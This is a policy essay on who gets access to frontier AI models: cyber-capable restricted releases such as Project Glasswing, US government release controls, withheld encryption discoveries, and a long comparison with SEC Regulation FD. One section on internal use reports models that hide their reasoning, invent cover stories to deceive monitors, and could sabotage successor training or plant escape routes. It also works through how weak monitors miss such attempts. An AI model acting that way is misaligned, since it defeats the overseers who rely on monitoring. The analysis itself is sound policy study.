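Most leads will probably fade, because the leading developers are close to one another and first place changes hands. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier network test, but OpenAI's models were the first to solve the harder one, Zero Energy. AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so Anthropic may already have a model that matches OpenAI's.

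The need for money also limits a leader. Expanding its computing power takes chips, buildings and electricity, and the investors who pay for them want to see sales.

Slow adoption gives rivals more time to catch up. If a hospital needs nine months to approve a new system and rivals catch up in three, the leader may have no customers using its model by the time an equal one is available. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle in AI research, where the developer can use the model the day it is ready.

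Governments can also intervene, and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the US government is willing to influence who gets a model. Intervention may prevent a company from gaining too much power, but it doesn't necessarily spread that power. If a government restricts a model to itself and a few approved firms, the government may become the privileged user that others have reason to fear.

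These limits support each other and could fail together. If a leader stopped selling its best models, rivals would have nothing to imitate, investors would have to accept promises in place of revenue, and regulators would know less about what they were supposed to control. This seems unlikely while several developers are close behind. It becomes more plausible if one developer finds a method the others can't reproduce and has enough money to operate without sales.

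### Signs that a lead is growing or shrinking

No single observation can settle whether a lead is compounding, but several together can make one answer much more likely.

| What to watch | A growing lead | A shrinking lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a result | Stays the same or gets longer while progress speeds up | Falls faster than the doubling time |
| Releases | The developer finishes several models for each one it sells | The developer releases each model before finishing the next |
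| Computing power | A rising share goes to internal research | Customers get a steady or rising share |
| Business strategy | The developer stops selling a capability and enters the industry that used it | Competing firms in that industry can all buy it |
| Cyber ability | One developer's models alone pass the hardest tests for many months | Other developers' models soon pass them and defenders fix the flaws |
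| Early access | The same few partners get every new model first, and critics drop off the list | The list grows and critics stay on it |

Outsiders can observe some of these signs more easily than others. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on the market attracts reports from users, researchers and journalists, while a model used only inside a company does not. A US federal bill they examine would let regulators demand a developer's code and model weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to investigate. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see live monitoring data.

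Rivals' catch-up time is among the easiest signs to measure, because it requires only the dates on which different developers pass the same test. But it can shrink while the leader's advantage in capability grows. Suppose rivals took four months to match the leader last year and take three months now. If capability doubled every six months last year and doubles every three months now, the leader has gone from about 1.6 times as capable as its rivals (2^(4/6)) to twice as capable (2^(3/3)).

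## Deciding when restricted access is justified

Restricting access to a model may give a few companies large profits, and even some power, and still be right if releasing the model would do more harm. Five questions help decide whether a restriction is justified.

1. What harm would public release add? Only harm that attackers couldn't already do with public models counts.
2. Does early access help defenders? It does if they can fix flaws before attackers find them.
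3. Could the developer release a safeguarded version instead?
4. Did whoever chose the recipients use stated criteria? An excluded firm should be able to find out what would qualify it.
5. When does the restriction end? A date is best, but a condition that outsiders can check will do.

Suppose that releasing a model would add $40 million a week in expected damage from cyberattacks, and that withholding it costs the people who can't use it a total of $15 million a week. Withholding it is better at first. If defenders' repairs reduce the added damage by 10 percent a week, the damage falls below $15 million after ten weeks, and the restriction should end. Now suppose the developer could also release a version whose safeguards prevent 90 percent of the damage and preserve 80 percent of the benefit. That version would add $4 million a week in damage and give users $12 million a week in benefits.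 In that case, the developer should release the safeguarded version at once and restrict only the version without safeguards.

Restricting access to a model has no security justification if it prevents no real harm, however carefully the developer chose the recipients. Vague criteria for choosing recipients or a missing end date are reasons to fix the arrangement, but not necessarily to release the model.

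### Claude Mythos, March to October 2026

In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos. The news caused shares in cybersecurity companies to fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software.

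Anthropic named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the Linux Foundation; and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. JPMorganChase was the only bank named, but the unnamed organizations may have included other large financial firms.

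Anthropic gave partners the model for defensive security work. It did not say in its announcement whether they could trade on what they found, and nothing in the announcement suggests that JPMorganChase used the model for anything but security. The access was still valuable, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if some 50 organizations shared them equally.

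There was strong evidence that public release would have added harm. Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic was judging its own product, and warning that a model is dangerously capable also promotes it. But OpenAI soon limited the release of a similar model, which made it less likely that Anthropic's caution was only marketing.

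Defenders need a head start long enough to fix flaws as well as find them. By June 2, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part. If partners could repair 500 a week, repairing 10,000 would take 20 weeks. Releasing the model after four weeks would leave 8,000 unrepaired flaws for attackers to rediscover.

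The benefit to everyone else depends on what the partners repair. When the Linux Foundation helps fix Linux, it protects anyone who installs the update. A bank that fixes its own payment system protects itself and its customers, but a rival bank with similar flaws stays exposed.

Leicht (2026), in *Cut Off*, made this complaint on behalf of security start-ups and US allies, who had found only a few American corporations on the list of partners. Leicht accepts that the security concerns are genuine but thinks they are only one cause of restricted access. Developers are also short of computing power, so serving one more customer takes capacity from another, and they want to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. A developer could therefore have commercial reasons to keep a restriction after the security reason has gone, which is why the end date matters.

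Anthropic answered part of the complaint on June 2, when it announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its criterion was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible because it favors organizations whose repairs protect many others. But it offers little to a small hospital or a start-up, and Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals to eventually need such tools.

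In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. It instead released a model without those abilities. Later in June, ordinary customers could use the safeguarded Claude Fable 5, while the less limited Claude Mythos 5 stayed restricted. The risk that a model could be used to break into computers therefore no longer delayed access for people such as accountants and novelists.

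From April until Fable 5's release, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview's abilities to keep a few of them from attackers. It planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is a reasonable explanation for a delay of about two months but would be a poor one for a year.

Anthropic never set an end date for the remaining restriction. On October 6, it replaced the single list of partners with three access tiers that security professionals can apply for, and moved existing partners into a tier called Specialized Access. An application process is fairer than an invitation if Anthropic applies its criteria consistently.

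The head start is also running out. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This is a reason to give more defenders access quickly, because once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding Mythos mainly handicaps the defenders who don't have it.

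### US government control of releases, June to December 2026

Until June, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. That month an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It created no licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1, but Mythos 5 was available only to US organizations that the government had approved. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners in June, and released it to the public later. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the voluntary system amounts to licensing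 in practice.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the hardest part to justify from public evidence. Fable 5 already had safeguards, so withdrawing it made sense only if officials thought the safeguards didn't work or that foreign users were dangerous despite them. Withdrawing Mythos 5 also took the newest model away from defenders. Officials may have known of a serious flaw, in which case a 19-day suspension would be a modest precaution.

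GPT-5.6 Sol raises a similar doubt. In September, OpenAI planned to release a stronger model, Astra, broadly and to limit only its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If that was safe enough, a broad release of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards might have been safe enough in June. However, OpenAI's safeguards may have improved over the summer, and the government had much less experience of such decisions in June.

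The choice of recipients is the weakest point. The administration has reportedly given only selected companies a preview of its review framework. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details. A developer that has seen the framework can plan its next launch around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. A firm that wants early access can't find out how to qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar firms alike.

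The government's role may also be larger than these cases suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions prevented harm. VandeHei still considers the government's handling smart and proactive, and notes that no other federal agency has the expertise to test the best models for these dangers.

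The NSA's expertise comes with a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits from unfixed flaws. Leicht points out that if the NSA had a stock of secret flaws, it would want to know which of them a new model could find, so it could use them before they were fixed. Leicht also expects the US government to eventually use control over access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. This is a prediction, but the return of Mythos 5 to US organizations shows how little say an ally has. Leicht advises allies to offer cheap energy for American data centers in exchange for contracts that guarantee access, so that American companies would lose money if the government cut the allies off.

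### The encryption weaknesses, July to December 2026

The restricted item in this case was a discovery, though it came from restricted models. Developers had published similar work before. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so researchers could learn a great deal from the paper while criminals could exploit almost nothing in it.

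Other discoveries did affect systems in use. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks since summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The companies said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

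Unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). Reportedly, Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google's work had stopped in November. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported on December 8 that the agency disputed these accounts.

In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA and two other US bodies first told the public that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Several large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. Robinson reports in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*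 that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that the details had to wait. The US government therefore knew first, and at least one private company learned more than the public did.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings internally and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

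Withholding the methods is easy to justify because millions of systems still use the older encryption, and replacing it takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. Defenders can also act without knowing the methods, because the newer standards don't share the weakness.

Refusing to name the algorithms is more debatable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named none either, leaving everyone else to work from hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, studied which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance and inferred that the problem might be an attack on a common type called 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard something similar from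 a source. If the inference is right, skilled attackers could make it too, and silence mainly hurts defenders, such as a hospital IT department deciding which of its 200 systems to replace first. If it is wrong, attackers would learn where to look from an official announcement.

Soghoian wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to more information if they spoke. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about how serious the problem is.

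Stopping the research would go much further than withholding results. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the work. The two companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, reply that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both concerns can be valid, and better security reduces the risk of theft without stopping the search for flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has partly sided with the government, calling encryption a special case in which officials should decide "who sees what when."

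According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has also proposed that researchers on sensitive projects hold security clearances and that the agency see any important finding first. This would help the NSA warn defenders, but it would also let the agency exploit a weakness before anyone else knew about it. A fair rule would therefore need a deadline for telling those who can fix the weakness.

No one has announced when the secrecy will end. Replacing the old encryption would be an imperfect end point, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If an adversary copied a medical record in 2025, a new encryption system installed in 2027 won't protect that copy. The companies could still name the affected algorithms well before they publish the methods, and set a date for reviewing whether the methods need to stay secret.

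Prices moved sharply after the December 2 announcement. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, fell more than 8 percent on December 3, to about $51,000, before recovering to about $54,000. The whole cryptocurrency market lost nearly 9 percent, or almost $200 billion. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gives a larger fall but nearly the same low, probably because the two reports use different starting prices. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks closed up 13.5 and 14 percent, according to AFP's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*.

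Someone with advance notice who shorted $1 million of bitcoin just before an 8 percent fall would have made about $80,000 by buying back at the lowest price, but only about $26,000 after the recovery. None of these reports describes trading by anyone who knew about the announcement in advance, and the price moves are not evidence of it, because prices normally move sharply on important news. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also Glasswing partners, but investors had an obvious reason to buy shares in security companies after a security warning.

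Other news besides the announcement was also affecting bitcoin. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026), relaying a CoinDesk report, also mentions movements of coins from some of the oldest wallets and talk of higher US interest rates. A few days earlier, rumors that Anthropic was about to publish research on quantum computing and encryption had pushed the price below $58,000. It rebounded about a day later, after the company had published. To show that someone misused the secret, investigators would need to match unusual trades before December 2 to people who knew it.

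### Keeping a model from the public but using it inside

In all three cases, the developers could keep using models that the public couldn't. Patel argues that this is backward because a company that can't trust a model with customers should trust it even less to build its successor, which will have all of the same dangerous abilities and more. Patel reasons that a monitor too weak to catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon is also too weak to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data or giving that model hidden ways to escape.

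Patel would therefore let a developer use a model for AI research only after the public had used it for some time. The proposal leaves time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do such research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 to develop new models only after Fable 5 had been on sale for long enough.

The argument depends on why the developer is withholding the model. If a safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100,000 and outsiders make 10 million such requests, about 100 succeed. If only 200 vetted employees have access and they make no such requests, keeping the model inside the company prevents that harm. That was the reasoning behind Glasswing, where the developer feared that criminals would use the model to attack other people's computers.

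The calculation changes if the danger comes from the model itself. Say it takes 10 million actions while doing research and attempts sabotage in 1 percent of them, or 100,000 times. The same safeguard would miss about one attempt, which might be enough to do serious harm if it damaged every later model. Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Mills's sources also described models that hide their reasoning or invent cover stories to deceive the people monitoring them. For a model like that, Patel's argument is persuasive.

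Anthropic and OpenAI had replied to Mills about a week before Patel's essay appeared, so neither was answering Patel. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI cited only its new safety requirements, but slower releases don't by themselves make internal use safer. Anthropic's answer addresses the problem more directly, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether its own precautions are good enough.

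## What Regulation FD requires and what it changed

A company that decides who gets a new AI model first can reward its friends. Until 2000, listed American companies could do much the same with financial news. Managers told favored stock analysts and large investors about coming profits before telling the public, and the government could seldom prosecute them for it. The SEC responded with Regulation FD (for "Fair Disclosure"). It has been in force for 26 years, so its effects are much better documented than those of any rule on access to AI.

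Brokerage analysts forecast companies' profits and advise clients on which shares to buy. An analyst who hears from a finance chief that profits will disappoint can warn clients to sell, and whoever buys their shares takes the loss. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which explains Regulation FD, compares this with insider trading because in both cases a few people profit from access to managers rather than skill or hard work.

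Managers also gained influence over what analysts wrote. The SEC pointed to reports that companies had excluded analysts who published negative views from calls and meetings that other analysts could attend. An analyst who advised clients to sell risked losing access to the conversations that made their forecasts accurate.

Insider-trading law was a poor fit for selective disclosure because *Dirks* requires that the person who leaks the information benefit personally. A manager who briefs an analyst to help the company may gain nothing personally. In 1991 the SEC settled a case against an executive, Phillip Stevens, on the theory that protecting his reputation was a sufficient benefit. Because of the settlement, no court tested the theory.

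The SEC proposed a rule about publication instead of asking the courts to stretch *Dirks* further. Harvey Goldschmid, the rule's main architect, feared that under that approach the stigma of fraud and the threat of private lawsuits would stop managers from having legitimate conversations with investors, as quoted in *Private Investor Meetings in Public Firms* (Bengtzen, 2017). Nearly 6,000 people and organizations commented on the proposal, most of them individual investors who supported it. Many companies and securities firms objected that managers would stop talking, and the SEC narrowed the rule in response. The commissioners approved it on August 10, 2000, according to the SEC's *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000), and it took effect on October 23.

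### Who and what the rule covers

If a covered company gives inside information about itself to a covered recipient, it must give the public the same information. The table summarizes the coverage, using the current text of *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* and *§ 243.101 Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
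| Companies | Those with securities registered with the SEC, or that must file regular reports with it | Foreign governments, most foreign companies and most investment funds |
| Speakers | Directors, executives, investor-relations and public-relations officers, and anyone else who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders for the company | Other staff, and anyone who leaks in breach of a duty to the company |
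| Recipients | Brokers, investment advisers, large investment managers, funds and their associates, and shareholders who are likely to trade on the news | The company's own staff, people who owe it a duty of trust, and people who expressly promise to keep the news confidential |

The SEC's first draft covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. The final version leaves out ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers, business partners, journalists and government agencies. Disclosures to a supplier that owns shares are still covered if the company could reasonably expect the supplier to trade on them. The rule also applies when an executive has a junior employee pass on the message, because the SEC treats the executive as the speaker.

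Regulation FD originally let companies share inside information with credit-rating agencies for use in ratings, but the SEC removed that exemption in 2010, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2023), a guide for lawyers. Agencies can still receive the information if they promise to keep it confidential. The rule also exempts initial public offerings and most communications about other registered sales of securities.

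Regulation FD uses the ordinary legal test of materiality. Companies asked for a fixed list of material facts, but the SEC refused because the same kind of fact can matter much more to one company than to another. It did name subjects that need careful review, including earnings, mergers, and new products or discoveries. It also warned that an executive who privately tells an analyst that profits will be higher than, lower than, or even the same as forecast has probably broken the rule.

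Analysts may still combine small facts into a valuable conclusion, which lawyers call a *mosaic*. Suppose a retailer tells an analyst that one of its ten warehouses has added a Saturday shift. Most investors would not care, but if the analyst has spent a month counting trucks at the other nine, the remark may confirm that sales are up 10 percent. The retailer has done nothing wrong, and the analyst may trade on the conclusion or sell it to clients. But the retailer may not break a material fact into small pieces and give those to the analyst.

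### When and how a company must publish

How soon a company must publish information it has disclosed selectively depends on what the speaker knew. A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. An executive who blurts out a figure they know to be material and nonpublic has therefore made an intentional disclosure, even if they hadn't planned to. The company must publish intentionally disclosed information at the same time as the disclosure. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours after a senior official learns of the mistake or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

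A company can publish by filing a Form 8-K (a short public report of important news) with the SEC, or by any other method likely to reach investors broadly. For planned announcements, the SEC suggested a press release, then advance notice of a conference call, then a call that anyone could hear. In 2000 it doubted that a company's website was enough by itself. In 2008 it accepted websites that investors already recognized as a source of company news. In 2013, after Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, posted on a personal Facebook page, it extended the same test to social media. According to Free Writings, an executive's personal account would probably still fail the test unless the company had told investors to watch it, and so would a speech at an open shareholder meeting that nobody broadcast.

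The confidentiality exemption requires recipients to promise to keep the information secret, but it doesn't require them to promise not to trade on it. The SEC assumed that insider-trading law would deal with anyone who promised secrecy and then traded, but the case against Mark Cuban cast doubt on that assumption.

Regulation FD creates no general duty to reveal anything. A company developing a product in secret may stay silent about it unless some other rule requires a report. It breaks Regulation FD only if it tells a covered outsider and not the public. The European Union goes further and generally requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, though it lets them delay under certain conditions. The American rule controls who may hear first, so a company can obey it by publishing more or by saying less in private. Much of the argument over the rule has been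 about which response companies would choose.

Shareholders cannot sue a company merely for breaking the rule, because a failure to publish is not in itself a violation of Rule 10b-5 (FindLaw, *§ 17.243.102 No effect on antifraud liability*). The SEC can order the company to stop, ask a court for an injunction, seek a fine, or pursue the executive responsible. The SEC must show that someone acted knowingly or recklessly, which protects companies that made an honest mistake in a close case.

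### A slip on a private call

Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Thursday, the finance chief of a listed software company tells a fund manager on a private call that a major product will ship on the 20th. The finance chief reasonably believes the company announced the date that morning, but a colleague had postponed the announcement. The fund manager checks the news, finds no announcement and starts buying shares.

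At 5 p.m. on Friday, the head of investor relations reads the notes of the call and recognizes the mistake. The 24 hours end at 5 p.m. on Saturday, but trading next opens at 9:30 a.m. on Monday. The later time applies, so the company has until Monday morning at the most, though it should put out a press release on Friday evening if it can. If the head of investor relations had noticed the mistake at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, the limit would have been 11 a.m. on Wednesday.

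By Friday evening, the fund manager has had eight and a half hours of normal trading. If the fund bought 20,000 shares at an average of $101 and the announcement lifts the price to $106, the fund has made $100,000. The company has complied with Regulation FD. The fund manager has probably broken no US law either, because the rule binds only the company and its representatives, and the finance chief sought no personal benefit. The company could have asked the fund manager to keep the news confidential and not trade, but the rule did not require it to.

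If the finance chief had disclosed the date knowing that it was secret, the company would have broken the rule immediately, and a press release on Friday would not have undone the breach.

### Enforcement from Siebel Systems to 2026

Bengtzen counts 13 enforcement actions between October 2000 and February 2017. Twelve ended in settlements, five of them without any fine. Companies paid $3 million in total, and individual executives paid $325,000.

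The thirteenth, *SEC v. Siebel Systems* (2005), was the only one of these that the SEC took to court. Siebel, a software company, had paid $250,000 to settle an earlier case. In 2003 its chief executive publicly gave a gloomy account of its business. Soon afterward, its finance chief gave investors a more cheerful account at a private meeting and a private dinner. According to the SEC, one institution that had been betting against the shares switched to a bet of similar size in their favor. The next day the shares rose 8 percent, on twice the normal volume.

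The judge dismissed the case because the private remarks had added nothing material to the public ones. The finance chief had mentioned some $5 million deals in preparation, but the chief executive had already told the public to expect some deals above that size. The SEC argued that the public statement was only a prediction, while the private one described deals already under way. The judge replied that policing verb tenses would place "an unreasonable burden" on companies. The jump in the share price suggests that investors did learn something useful, perhaps from the speaker's manner. An analyst at the bank that hosted the dinner noted that "the body language was positive," which is hard to regulate with a rule about disclosing facts.

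Bengtzen believes the defeat made the SEC more cautious. Seven of the 13 cases, including the one it lost, date from 2002 to 2005, and only six from the next 11 years. Fewer cases could also mean that companies had learned to comply, so we can't tell from the count alone how much the defeat mattered.

The SEC's next major court case came in 2021, when it sued AT&T and three of its investor-relations executives. In early 2016, weak smartphone sales were about to leave AT&T's revenue below analysts' forecasts. The SEC alleged that the executives privately called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal figures so that they would lower their forecasts and AT&T would not fall short. In September 2022 a judge declined to rule for either side without a trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, more than twice what all companies together had paid in the cases up to early 2017.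 The executives paid $25,000 each. Neither they nor AT&T admitted or denied the allegations.

In 2024 the betting company DraftKings paid $200,000 after its public-relations firm posted about the company's strong growth on the chief executive's personal social media accounts. The firm soon removed the posts, but DraftKings did not give the news to all investors until its earnings report a week later. Benson, in *SEC Charges Public Company With Regulation FD Violation Over CEO's Social Media*, describes enforcement in the rule's first 24 years as rare but slowly rising.

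That rise may not continue. *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*, a white paper on fiscal 2025, reports that overall enforcement fell after the administration changed in January 2025, and that the SEC now concentrates on intentional misconduct. Careless remarks and late corrections would be low priorities under that policy.

The rule has hardly changed. As of July 2026, the SEC had last amended its central provision in 2011. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file financial reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) notes that Regulation FD would stay in place. But the law firm SRFC warns that longer gaps between reports could leave companies with more inside information and raise the risk of selective disclosure. If news arises evenly over time, the average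 wait for the next report would grow from about six weeks to three months. Atkins (2026) points out in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that companies would still decide how often to announce earnings, so they could choose to shorten that wait.

### What changed for analysts and ordinary investors

Comparing the stock market before and after October 2000 doesn't isolate the effect of Regulation FD, because too much else changed around that time. By April 2001, US exchanges had finished switching from prices in fractions of a dollar, often sixteenths, to prices in cents. When a $20 share quoted in sixteenths bounced between two neighboring prices, it moved by 6.25 cents, or 0.31 percent. After the switch, it could move by one cent, or 0.05 percent. Measured volatility could therefore fall even if investors knew as much as before.

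Technology shares also collapsed from 2000 to 2002. The downturn made profits harder to forecast and led brokerage firms to cut staff, so analysts might have disagreed more, or followed fewer companies, even without the new rule. Accounting scandals and the reforms that followed complicate comparisons with later years.

The critics mainly predicted that companies would say less and that earnings reports would come as bigger surprises. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) tested this in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* by comparing share prices before earnings announcements with the prices just after them. If a share trades at $20 before the announcement and $21 afterward, the earlier price was off by about 5 percent. These differences became smaller after the rule took effect, which means prices before the announcements were more accurate. The study found no reliable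 change in the size of analysts' errors or in how much their forecasts differed from one another. Companies published considerably more forecasts and other forward-looking statements about earnings.

In *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, Bailey, Li, Mao and colleagues (2003) adjusted for decimal pricing and found no significant change in volatility around earnings releases. They too found that companies published more, but only about the current quarter. Analysts' forecasts differed more, and forecasting beyond the current quarter seemed to become harder. Trading volume around the releases also rose, which they attributed to greater differences of opinion.

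These two studies disagree about whether analysts' forecasts became more scattered, and the downturn could explain part of any increase. Neither found that the public had less information about the current quarter. That is good evidence against the worst predictions, though it comes from the first few quarters under the rule, when companies may have been unusually careful.

Smaller surprises don't prove that managers had stopped favoring certain analysts. Gintschel and Markov (2004) looked for more direct evidence in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*. If analysts had been passing on secrets from managers, their reports should have moved prices less once the secrets stopped. The average price movement when analysts issued new information fell by 28 percent after the regulation took effect. The drop also differed among brokerage firms and types of company, which a loss of special access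 explains better than a general change in the market does.

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) provide the most persuasive evidence in *Sell-Side School Ties*. They matched analysts with senior executives who had attended the same university, then compared the analysts' recommendations on those executives' companies with their recommendations on other companies. Between 1993 and 2006, the recommendations with a school tie did better by up to 6.6 percent a year. The advantage was 9.36 percent a year before Regulation FD and close to zero afterward.

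Cohen and colleagues also studied analysts in the United Kingdom, which had not changed its rules on selective disclosure in the same way, and found that school ties remained valuable there throughout the period. British shares also fell sharply from 2000 to 2002, so a falling market is unlikely to explain why the advantage vanished only in the United States. The comparison can't rule out the effect of other American reforms, such as a 2003 settlement with regulators that stopped large US banks from paying analysts for helping to win investment-banking business. But it is hard to see why that would remove the benefit of having gone to college with the chief executive, unless the benefit had been private information.

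### What the rule cost smaller companies

A small company that replaces private analyst briefings with an open call may find that nobody attends, whereas a large company's call will draw hundreds of listeners. The SEC recognized part of this problem in 2000, when it advised companies to use additional channels if the major news services routinely ignored their press releases. But publishing a fact doesn't make anyone study it, and an analyst may have started following a small company only because of a private conversation.

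Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) found in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* that after Regulation FD took effect, small companies lost on average 17 percent of the analysts who followed them, while large companies gained 7 percent. Small companies' cost of capital, the return investors demand for putting money into them, also rose. This increase was larger for companies with complicated businesses and for those that lost analysts.

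A higher cost of capital makes it more expensive for a company to grow. Suppose investors expect a small company to earn $10 million a year indefinitely. If they demand a 10 percent return, the company is worth $100 million. If they demand 11 percent, it is worth about $91 million and must sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. Its existing shareholders, including the small investors the rule was meant to protect, bear that cost.

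The downturn makes the size of this effect uncertain. Brokerage firms that were cutting staff had good reason to drop small companies first, because those companies' shares produced little trading and few commissions. But the effect was stronger for complicated businesses, which fits the view that some information is difficult to convey in a press release. An engineer can explain an unfamiliar product to an analyst better in an hour of questions and answers than a company can in a public statement.

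Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the rule had reduced selective disclosure, but that some information about small companies and technology companies appeared to have been lost. The smallest companies were disproportionately affected. The reduction in selective disclosure gave individual investors a fairer chance when trading shares in large companies and took an advantage away from well-connected analysts.

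### How investors kept their private access

Regulation FD left private meetings legal, and they became a large business. Bengtzen cites figures that North American companies held an average of 153 one-on-one meetings with investors a year, 90 of them with a senior manager present. General Electric had about 400 meetings a year with analysts and investors. The number of investor conferences, where many such meetings take place, rose from about 2,000 in 1999 to just over 16,000 in 2007. Investors were paying brokers more than $1 billion a year to arrange meetings, a service known as "corporate access."

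These meetings are lawful as long as managers disclose nothing material. Investors can ask about strategy, check their assumptions and judge how confident the managers seem. Hedge funds accounted for more than half of US companies' investor meetings, although they held about 6 percent of the shares. Companies may meet hedge funds because the funds trade heavily, or because the brokers who arrange the meetings want to please their best customers.

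Private meetings with managers seem to help investors trade. In a study that Bengtzen describes, Solomon and Soltes (2015) obtained records of every private meeting between investors and one New York-listed company's senior managers. Hedge funds that met the managers made better-informed trades than other investors who met them. The four most frequent visitors were all hedge funds, and the most frequent came 22 times in 22 quarters. Solomon and Soltes could not tell whether the managers told hedge funds more or the hedge funds understood the same answers better, and a single company may not be typical.

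In another study that Bengtzen cites, Bushee, Jung and Miller examined many companies at invitation-only conferences. They found more informed trading during the private meetings, enough to earn an investor 0.4 to 0.6 percent over three days. On a $10 million position, that is $40,000 to $60,000 before trading costs. An investor who can repeat gains like these at many conferences can justify paying a lot for access.

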